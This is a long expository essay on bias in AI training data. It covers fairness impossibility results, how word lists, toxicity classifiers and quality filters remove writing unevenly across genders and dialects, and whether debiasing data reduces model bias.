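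Researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s (Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). How much the conflicts matter in practice depends on how closely people require the measures to match. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the theorems often overstated the practical trade-off, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that allowing small violations can make several criteria roughly compatible, especially when the model is accurate. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When base rates are far apart and prediction is poor, someone has to decide which measure to give up.

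A common way to equalize errors between groups is to use a different cutoff for each, but then people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, which matches the first group's.

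### What the theorems mean for data

These theorems concern predictions, so they do not rule out court records that list every reoffence correctly and include equal numbers from each group. But they limit a data team's ability to prepare data so that any model trained on them would be fair by every measure.

Smola and Smola tested this hope by asking whether records can be turned into features that carry no information about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, and still predict the outcome. When base rates differ, features that meet both conditions have no predictive value. Features that meet them approximately can still be useful, within a limit. Suppose a model flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of others in both groups, and the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.2. The model flags 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. Smola and Smola's formula multiplies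 the difference in base rates (0.3) by the difference between the 80% and 20% flagging rates (0.6) to get a minimum gap of 0.18, which is exactly the gap here. A team could reduce it only by making the model less informative or by allowing error rates to differ between the groups.

Base rates are also data, though, and may be wrong. True reoffending is usually impossible to measure. Chouldechova notes that COMPAS studies count recorded reoffending, and that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics then available. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%, and a model trained on those records would probably learn the difference in policing. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) discusses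 a similar case, in which police arrest one group more often for the same crimes.

If the groups really are alike, a team that corrected the records would remove both the error and the clash. If they aren't, relabelling people until the base rates match would only hide the clash until someone used the model on real defendants. The theorems therefore still leave the team to choose between Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions.

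Base rates can also change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who adjust their behaviour to the penalties and rewards that follow a decision. An institution could set these so that both groups behave alike, which would make equal error rates compatible with equally meaningful decisions. But it might have to punish or reward people differently for the same decision depending on their group, which many would call unfair in another way.

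### Goals with a stated norm

A team that states its norm and purpose can define unbiased data, for example as data that match the pool of qualified managers in a study of promotion. Exact definitions are possible in harder cases too. Jones and Glocker call medical data unbiased if, once a model has the parts of an image that the disease itself affects, the parts that reveal a patient's group don't further help it predict the label. This definition depends on a diagram of what causes what, which a medical expert has to draw and defend.

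Zhao and colleagues interviewed a curator who doubted that such checks could get started. The curator had built a geographically varied image dataset but couldn't measure its fairness without another dataset that was already fair, so "you are arguing in circles". The argument is circular if the only available standard is another dataset of the same kind, but not if the standard comes from elsewhere, such as a count of how many people live in each region.

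Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite list of fairness criteria still leaves some other criterion violated. The photographs could have the right number of women, of the right ages, and still show the women smiling and the men at their desks. If the team added a criterion for that, a critic could find another difference. So meeting a stated norm never proves that data are unbiased in every way.

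But the proof treats every difference between groups as a possible fault, though many don't matter to anyone. Smola and Smola also grant that a limited set of criteria, such as the averages of a fixed number of features, can be checked completely. They advise choosing criteria deliberately for the people affected, which is possible only if some criteria matter more than others.

### Faults on almost any norm

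Some repairs don't seem to require a choice of norm. Suppose 20 photographs in the executive set have the wrong gender label and another 30 are accidental duplicates. The researcher, the investor and the company all want these errors fixed, since none of them can reach their target with a wrong count.

Jones and Glocker created errors of this kind on purpose. They divided the patients in medical image datasets into two groups by age, sex, race or skin type, and marked a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Then they compared models trained on the altered labels with models trained on the originals. Where the images gave little sign of a patient's group, accuracy didn't fall significantly, because the model learned what the disease looks like from the other group. Where the group was easy to detect, as with sex in chest X-rays, the model learned the false labels for the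 mislabelled group and did worse on it. Marking sick people as healthy is an error whatever one's theory of justice, and the researchers could measure the damage because they had the original labels.

Errors are harder to identify when there is no correct answer. Two labellers who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both be reporting their reactions accurately. Several curators in Zhao and colleagues' study wanted to keep such disagreement, and one complained that taking the majority's label can "squash or stifle diverse opinions". Another said that quality filters had removed African-American vernacular as imperfect English. One team may need data that another considers noise, so a team should be able to name the fact that an item gets wrong before deleting the item as an error.

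### Better without a picture of the best

A team can also make progress without agreeing on an ideal. Someone who wants 40% women in the executive set and someone who wants 50% disagree about where to stop, but both would support removing 400 men from the set to raise the share of women from 15% to 25%.

The philosophy of justice offers a parallel. The economist Amartya Sen (2008), in his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, thinks that philosophers have spent too much effort describing a perfectly just society. As the political theorist Valentini summarises his claim, knowing what such a society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the societies people could actually have. In Sen's example, being told that the Mona Lisa is the best painting in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Knowing the best option isn't sufficient either, because an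 option that resembles it more may be worse. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine. Similarly, a team could raise the share of women among pictures of executives to 40% by adding stock photographs of models in suits, which would bring the share closer to the norm but make the pictures less accurate.

Comparisons fail when norms conflict. The researcher who wants 10% women would count deleting 400 men as a loss. In the California test, one sample had the lower error and the other had the smaller gap, and nobody can rank them without deciding how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) makes this objection to Sen. It argues that people who want to improve a society must also weigh principles against each other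 and decide whether one generation should make sacrifices for later ones, and that they need a theory of perfect justice to do so. That seems too strong, since people can weigh two goods without knowing the ideal mixture, but they do need some view of how much each good matters.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) applies the same debate to machine learning. It treats fairness measures as small ideals and finds that they share the weaknesses of large ones. The measures give a decision-maker no guidance on what to do when others have failed in their duties, and because they compare groups, they miss wrongs that involve no comparison. Having equal numbers of men and women in a set of executives' photographs, for example, doesn't settle what a data team owes to women whom company boards turned down unfairly, and every photograph could still have been taken without consent.

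### An archive of old newspapers

Historical archives are a difficult case for all these replies, because prejudice is part of what they record. Suppose a library has 1,000 newspaper editorials from 1900 about votes for women. 240 are in favour and 760 against, and 700 of those against are openly contemptuous of women. A data team deletes those 700 to remove sexism. Of the 300 that remain, 240, or 80%, support the vote. A historian who asks a model trained on them what newspapers thought in 1900 may be told that most were in favour, when 76% of the original editorials were opposed. That answer would understate the opposition faced by the women who campaigned for the vote.

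A company that wants a chatbot to write job advertisements today has good reason to leave out the 700 editorials. Each user has a clear goal, but no single version of the archive serves both. The complete archive is also biased by some norms. Few newspaper owners were women, so the editorials are a poor record of what the public believed, though they are a good record of what newspapers printed.

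Only some apparent faults in data are errors by every standard. If a librarian scanned the same page twice, the second copy is a mistake for any use. But if 40 newspapers reprinted the same editorial, the copies are evidence of how widely it was read, and a program that keeps only one would destroy that evidence. The same is true of labels. An 1890 editorial dated 1910 has the wrong date for any use. But a hospital record from the period that lists a woman's illness as "hysteria" may misstate her condition while accurately recording what the doctor wrote, so correcting it would help someone studying diseases but mislead anyone using the record to study doctors.

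Comparison helps with repairs that the historian and the company agree on, such as fixing dates. It doesn't help with the 700 editorials, for which the team has to choose a purpose or make two versions.

### Incoherent or underspecified

The complaint that deletion falsifies the record also relies on a norm, that an archive should show what people printed. The archive therefore does not prove that removing bias is a confused idea.

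Two uses of "unbiased" fail completely. The first means unbiased without reference to any standard, which leaves nothing for the data to conform to or depart from. The second means unbiased by every defensible standard at once. No set of photographs could meet that requirement in the executive case, because it would have to be 10%, 40% and 50% women at the same time. People who promise neutral data for every purpose come close to one of these uses, and it is fair to call their promise incoherent.

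The four premises don't support that charge against anyone else. They show that the goal of unbiased data is underspecified, because the word "unbiased" is incomplete on its own, much as "turn left" is incomplete for two people who face each other. Context often completes it, as with the thermometer readings, and where it doesn't, the team can add a norm and a purpose. Underspecification is still a serious fault when a team deletes 625 photographs and reports only that it removed bias, because someone chose the 40% and users can't tell who or why.

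## What filters remove, and from whom

Because a data team can't review billions of pages by hand, it has to turn its chosen norm into a rule that software can follow. The rule is usually much cruder than the norm. For example, "clean" may become the absence of certain words, and "high quality" may become similarity to Wikipedia.

### How a word becomes a rule

The simplest rule is a blocklist. One of the best known is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which staff at the picture agency Shutterstock wrote to keep certain words out of search suggestions. They call its contents subjective and say they chose them by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The makers of C4 used the list to delete every web page that contained even one of its words. The list includes "sex", so a clinic's page about contraception would probably be deleted, even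 though nobody had decided to exclude that subject.

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a piece of text is toxic. People label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and the classifier learns which words and phrases go with each label. The team picks a threshold, as it does for a language filter, and removes text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless text.

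Because harmless text is far more common than abuse, a small error rate can mean that most deletions are mistakes. Suppose 10,000 sentences in a million are abusive, and a classifier flags 99% of them along with 4% of the others. It deletes 9,900 abusive sentences and 39,600 harmless ones, so four-fifths of what it deletes is harmless. Teams also choose which sources to screen for toxicity. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, uses separate thresholds for each source, and screens web pages and court cases for toxicity but not scientific papers.

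Quality filters like Olmo's learn from examples of good text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. Their examples of good text were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which gathers pages that Reddit users shared and others upvoted. For contrast, they used 240 million words from random web pages, which nobody had judged to be bad. The filter learned which words and short phrases distinguish the two sets, and used them to estimate the probability that a page belonged with the good text.

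Some newer filters rely on a language model's ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes how the makers of the dataset FineWeb-Edu had the model Llama 3 grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used 450,000 of these grades to train a smaller program and kept only pages that it scored at 3 or above, which removed about 92% of the text. A threshold of 2 would have kept about four times as much, according to figures in *GneissWeb* (2025), a report on another dataset.

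Such a filter can score a document on its style rather than its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles reversed the FineWeb-Edu filter's decision in about 7% of cases, and let in text that it would otherwise have excluded. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a model asked to grade quality in general gave inconsistent answers. The researchers switched to narrower targets, such as educational or toxic content, because "text quality" is "inherently ambiguous without further specification".

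### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several of these rules. They read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping out harmful text, from using only trusted sources to relying on a company's own safety policy. They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names in the text and match them to Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and birthplace. In the results, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

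| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mentions per sample before filtering* | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
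| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia (quality) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Likeness to OpenWebText (quality) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of Western men, but it removed so few mentions overall that women's share fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation in the sentences about Western women that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged, though it isn't among the five most common in the full samples. The flagged sentences about men covered much the same occupations as the rest.

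The quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The OpenWebText filter removed so many more mentions of men than of women that women's share of the remaining mentions would rise to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier give this less weight because quality filters are bad at finding harmful text, so the removal of these mentions of men isn't a side effect of removing harm. Their point about the cause is fair, but the filter still removes the mentions. Using the Shutterstock list and the OpenWebText filter together would probably increase women's share of mentions.

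There is strong evidence that quality filters miss harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, the Wikipedia filter keeps 85% of all sentences but a higher share of those that other filters had flagged as harmful (93.5% according to the paper's text, 90.5% according to its table). The OpenWebText filter keeps 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

They also write that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. This is true of women and men overall, but not of every group. Hatebase, a list of racist and misogynist terms, removed 0.6% of the mentions of post-colonial men and 0.5% of those of Western women. With Perspective, the difference between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample. The Hatebase figures also depend on some odd entries, since its five most frequent matches included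 "married to" and "of white", which occur in many harmless sentences.

Classifiers meant to detect the same thing often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. It flagged 90% of those that Perspective flagged, but Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, compared with 2,155 for profanity-check and 2,649 for Dolma's classifier. Perspective may have picked out only the clearest cases. Thresholds may also explain some of the disagreement, since Stranisci and Hardmeier set a cutoff of 0.8 for Perspective and profanity-check but used the labels from Dolma's classifier as given.

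Their history of filtering seems to be wrong in saying that Gao and colleagues used profanity-check to remove toxic text from the Pile. In *The Pile*, Gao and colleagues report using such a tool to measure how much profanity each part of the dataset contained, which fits their preference for documenting worrying content over deleting it. The profanity-check row therefore shows what the tool would delete, not what was removed from the Pile. Gao and colleagues also warn that the software flags "die", a German word for "the", whatever the context.

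All of these figures cover only people prominent enough to have a Wikipedia page, who are disproportionately Western and male. They also show only whom the deleted text was about, not who wrote it.

### Whose writing goes missing

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied both the subjects and the writers of text that filters removed. They compared C4 with a version that had passed every filter except the Shutterstock blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a banned word. The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

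Among the identity terms Dodge and colleagues checked, the list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. They read a sample of the deleted pages and classed 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the sample, however, was the kind of material the list's users wanted to remove.

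The gaps between dialects were larger. A program trained on 60 million tweets estimated which variety of English each document most resembled. By its estimates, the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

Part of the 42% may be web clutter rather than anybody's speech. In a later paper, *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 documents that the same program had assigned to their dialect. Even among the documents the program rated most likely to be in the dialect, the readers found features of it in only 23%. Many of the others they read were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Deas and colleagues also found that the blocklist did some of what its users wanted, since the readers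 judged fewer texts to be stereotyping or inappropriate after filtering than before.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to text in African American English than to text in the English associated with White Americans. The researchers used the same program to choose the texts, so the same doubt applies. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so favoring text that resembles an encyclopedia doesn't always lower a dialect's scores. The program found African American English in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered dataset, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu.

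Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and scored them with their copy of the GPT-3 filter. For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score with facts about the school and its area. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, scored higher on average.

Each difference is small on its own, but together they add up. Doubling an area's home values, for example, is associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score. One school might have 1,600 students and be in a wholly urban county where homes cost $600,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Another might have 400 students and be in a wholly rural county where homes cost $150,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. By the study's estimates, the first school's articles would score about 12 points higher. The measured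 factors explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Subject matter had a stronger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the filter's scores match other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. In 12,100 essays from an English test, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

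For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract each creator's interests, occupation and location from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages. The GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Whose pages were kept also depended on which text the filter was trained to treat as good writing. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, a filter trained on pages shared on Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages, and one trained on Wikipedia kept 33% of sopranos' pages.

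Filters that only check whether a page is in English also removed pages from some regions more often than others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others contained product and place names that the software didn't recognise as English.

However, the losses didn't always fall on people with less power. Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favour companies and other organisations over individuals, since organisations can pay editors, but nearly all the filters kept more of the individuals' pages, even on the same topic. The filters did tend to give lower scores to pages from people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak, and scores had no significant link with a country's economic output.

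### Photographs of women

Image filters can produce similar gaps. OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for its image generator, DALL·E 2. Staff trained classifiers on examples of each category and set the thresholds to catch as many such pictures as possible, even if that meant wrongly flagging many others. They reasoned that they could always train a model on more material later, but would find it hard to remove what it had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules.

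To see whom the filtering affected, the staff counted words in the captions. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. They suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers were themselves biased. They had noticed the problem when a test model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo".

OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and a filter leaves 86 and 94. Counting each remaining picture of a woman about 1.16 times and each of a man about 1.06 times restores the original balance. OpenAI's pictures weren't labeled this way, so it trained another classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of picture had been before filtering. After reweighting, the frequencies of the words "man" and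 "woman" were each within 1% of their original values.

Reweighting repairs only the imbalance that the filter caused. The unfiltered data already led to more pictures of male than female chief executives, and reweighting aims to return to that state. If the filter removes every photograph of breastfeeding, for instance, reweighting can't bring them back, because it only gives more weight to the pictures that remain.

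A filter can remove women at a higher rate even when it doesn't target sexual content. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines a common filter that keeps pictures whose captions fit them well, as scored by the model CLIP. The filter removed material related to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates, and often made groups already rare in the data even rarer.

### What a better classifier would fix

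Defenders of removal can reply that these are faults of crude tools. A word list matches words regardless of context, and several of the classifiers are small and old. A program that could classify text by its meaning would keep the clinic's page, the article about same-sex marriage and the sentence about who was married to whom.

A recent audit partly supports this reply. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and judged whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged, such as a review praising two queer characters. But the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't an error rate for the web as a whole.

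The same audit reports that the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people against 48.5% for cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the filters together could still have flagged sentences about women and men equally often. In that case, the percentages would show only that sexual vocabulary is a more common reason for flagging sentences about women.

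Considering a classifier that never misidentifies its target helps separate the effects of classifier errors from the effects of choosing that target. A perfect toxicity classifier would keep harmless writing in any dialect, eliminating the gaps caused by mistaking African American English for abuse. A perfect English detector would keep English pages from Eastern Asia, although someone would still have to decide what to do with pages in two languages. A perfect classifier of educational value wouldn't score a document differently because it was laid out like a Wikipedia article.

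Some gaps in removal rates would remain even if filters were perfect. If 14% of the pictures of women in a dataset were explicit and 6% of the pictures of men were, a perfect filter for explicit images would remove exactly those shares. OpenAI's filters were far from perfect, so their errors probably explain part of the gap it found, but the first cause it suspected doesn't depend on classifier errors. Likewise, a perfect filter for sexual text would still delete many sentences about pornographic actresses.

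According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for things like graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against producing images of women. A team can therefore reduce this kind of bias without giving up filtering, if it is willing to leave some mildly sexual images in the training data.

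Making quality filters more accurate may not help at all. Gururangan and colleagues' copy of the GPT-3 filter already classified 91.7% of its test material correctly. A perfect version would separate Wikipedia, books and popular links from random web pages without error, but it would still class the writing of home inspectors and rural teenagers as random web pages. A filter that measured educational value perfectly would also discard most everyday conversation in every dialect, and communities that mostly use the web to chat would lose the most. To keep their writing, developers would have to select for something other than educational value.

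People sometimes don't agree on what a classifier should learn. The three readers in Deas and colleagues' study all spoke African American English and had studied linguistics. They largely agreed on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether it reinforced stereotypes. A text may also lack the information needed to judge it. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and a web page often doesn't show who wrote it.

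The two students in the 2026 audit ran into the same difficulty with advertisements for sex work. They marked 41 sentences, including one about webcam performers, for removal because the wording treated sex workers as commodities. They wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. Both concerns for sex workers are reasonable, and someone would have to decide which matters more before a more accurate classifier could sort such advertisements.

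## Whether changing the data changes the model

In experiments, less biased data sometimes produce a less biased model and sometimes do not. A data team that settled all these disputes would have fixed only the dataset. People mostly worry about how a model treats job applicants, patients or people in photographs, and they assume that less biased data will make that treatment less biased.

### Proxies for a deleted attribute

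Deleting people's sex or race from the records is the simplest way to try to stop a model from using that information, but it often fails. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that other facts in the records, known as proxies, still carry the information.

In an invented set of hiring records, 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, but managers hired 50 of the men and 20 of the women. The data team removes sex from the records but keeps hobbies, and 60 of the women and none of the men play netball. Managers hired 12 of the netball players (20%), the same rate as for other women, and 58 of the remaining 140 applicants (41%). A model that learns these two rates will give every man a 41% chance of being hired and the women an average chance of 29%. Removing sex narrows the gap from 30 points to about 13, but another proxy for sex could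 widen it again.

Words can act as proxies too. Older language programs represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, learned from the words that appear near it. Researchers could measure how far a word such as "nurse" leaned towards "she" or "he", and two teams found ways to remove the lean, one by editing the finished vectors and the other by changing how the program learned them. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly each way and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The program was given no gender labels, but its clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words with one debiasing method and 85.6% with the other. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but its vector was still close to those of "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

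These methods changed the vectors, not the text, but Gonen and Goldberg's explanation also applies to data. A résumé-screening program could learn to give higher scores for words from the male cluster even if its data never included "he" or "she".

Photographs contain even more proxies. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell pictures labelled "male" from pictures labelled "female" while hiding more and more of each picture. They measured how often each classifier ranked a random pair of pictures, one with each label, in the right order, so guessing would score 50%. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the score was 93.4% for whole pictures and 70.8% with a rectangle covering the person. A classifier given only each picture's average colour still scored 58.0%, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports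 fields and many of the women were close to the camera.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is "largely infeasible", partly because a model may need some of them to recognise objects. But they don't claim that every cue leads to unequal treatment. An average colour that predicts gender slightly better than chance does no harm unless using it helps the model do its task.

### Balanced pictures, unbalanced predictions

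A team could instead leave gender visible and balance the numbers of men and women. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using COCO and imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with activities such as cooking. They discarded pictures until each label appeared with roughly equal numbers of men and women, then trained models to predict the labels. They then used another program to guess each person's gender from the model's predictions alone.

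Some of those guesses would be correct even if the model added no information about gender, because the true labels can also reveal it. The researchers therefore made a comparison set by adding random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Amplification is how much more often the program guessed correctly from the model's predictions than from this comparison set.

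| | COCO, all | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Correct guesses from model's predictions | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Correct guesses from comparison set | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Amplification (percentage points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing did not reduce amplification in either collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things in the pictures that nobody had labelled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, for example, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women, even though equal numbers of men and women cook in the pictures.

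However, the COCO model's predictions revealed gender less often after balancing (63.2% against 70.5%), although some of that drop may have come from training a less accurate model on about a quarter of the pictures. Wang and colleagues got better results by penalising the model during training when its internal features revealed gender, which cut amplification by 53–67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

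### What training and use can add

A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data because of its learning objective, the score that training tries to improve. Suppose 70 of 100 nurses in a dataset are women and a program has to guess each nurse's sex with no other information. If the objective counts correct guesses, the program does best by guessing "woman" every time, which gets 70 right but turns a 70% majority into 100%. Guessing "woman" at random 70% of the time would get only 58 right on average. If the objective rewarded accurate probabilities instead, the program would do best by giving each nurse a 70% chance of being a woman, which doesn't exaggerate the imbalance.

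*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, describes an earlier finding that image classifiers amplify bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is meant to identify. It also says that no study has measured, through every stage of training, how an imbalance in the data becomes bias in a language model. A team that wanted a model to match the real share of women in each occupation therefore wouldn't know what share to put in the data.

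The person using the model can add bias too. Image generators have a setting, called guidance, that controls how closely a picture follows the prompt, and users can change it after the data team has finished its work. In tests of Stable Diffusion 3, *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) found that guidance increased the majority gender's share in 75.0% of cases for mostly male occupations and 70.8% for mostly female ones.

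Models don't always exaggerate, however. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures of workers with labour statistics. The generator Gen-4 exaggerated gender gaps by 43.8% relative to the US workforce, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced them. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied speech translation programs that have to choose a masculine or feminine form for words such as "doctor". Most of these words were more often masculine in the training data, but none of the programs closely followed each word's usual gender in the data.

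### Two sources of the same bias

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing bias in the pretrained model makes the fine-tuned one fairer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model recognised male surgeons (those whose biographies had used "he") more reliably than female ones.

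The researchers then weakened RoBERTa's gender associations before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. When they replaced the pretrained model with an untrained one, almost the same pattern of bias appeared across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so the fine-tuning biographies alone were enough to produce it.

Cleaning the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem either. Balancing men's and women's biographies within each occupation barely changed the results. In another task, where RoBERTa learned to detect toxic comments, the team deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned certain identities, such as "gay". This removed the original pattern of bias from a model with no pretraining but not from the pretrained one, which classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that it had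 learned this from how people use the word on the web. Either the pretraining or the fine-tuning data could produce the bias, so cleaning only one achieved little.

Other research is more encouraging about correcting bias early. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that when models were fine-tuned on one task with an added objective of reducing bias, some of the benefit could carry over after they were fine-tuned on another task without that objective. Steed and colleagues think this fits their own results, since it also shows fine-tuning overwriting what a model learned earlier.

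In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues repeated the test with newer models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They filtered stereotypes out of a text dataset and balanced its mentions of different groups. This made the dataset less biased by their measures, but models fine-tuned on it didn't consistently do better on bias tests. They also criticise earlier studies for comparing a model fine-tuned on cleaned data with the original model. Fine-tuning can change a model's bias by itself, so the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the uncleaned data.

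### Changing the text before learning starts

Changing the pretraining text tests removal more directly, and it has had some success. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with small language models. The researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, so that "she is a nurse" also appeared as "he is a nurse". This made the text 59% longer. Bias grew steadily during training on the original text, but the added sentences largely stopped that growth. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the effect didn't come from repetition alone.

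In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues examined more than 780 versions of larger models, saved at different points in training. They measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than an alternative, for example a sentence calling Italians "lazy" over one calling them "diligent". A score of 50% means no overall preference. In one model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. Models also tended to prefer stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in their training text, which is good evidence that the text affects these preferences.

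The same researchers compared models trained on 25 mixtures of data and found much less consistent results. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality filter raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

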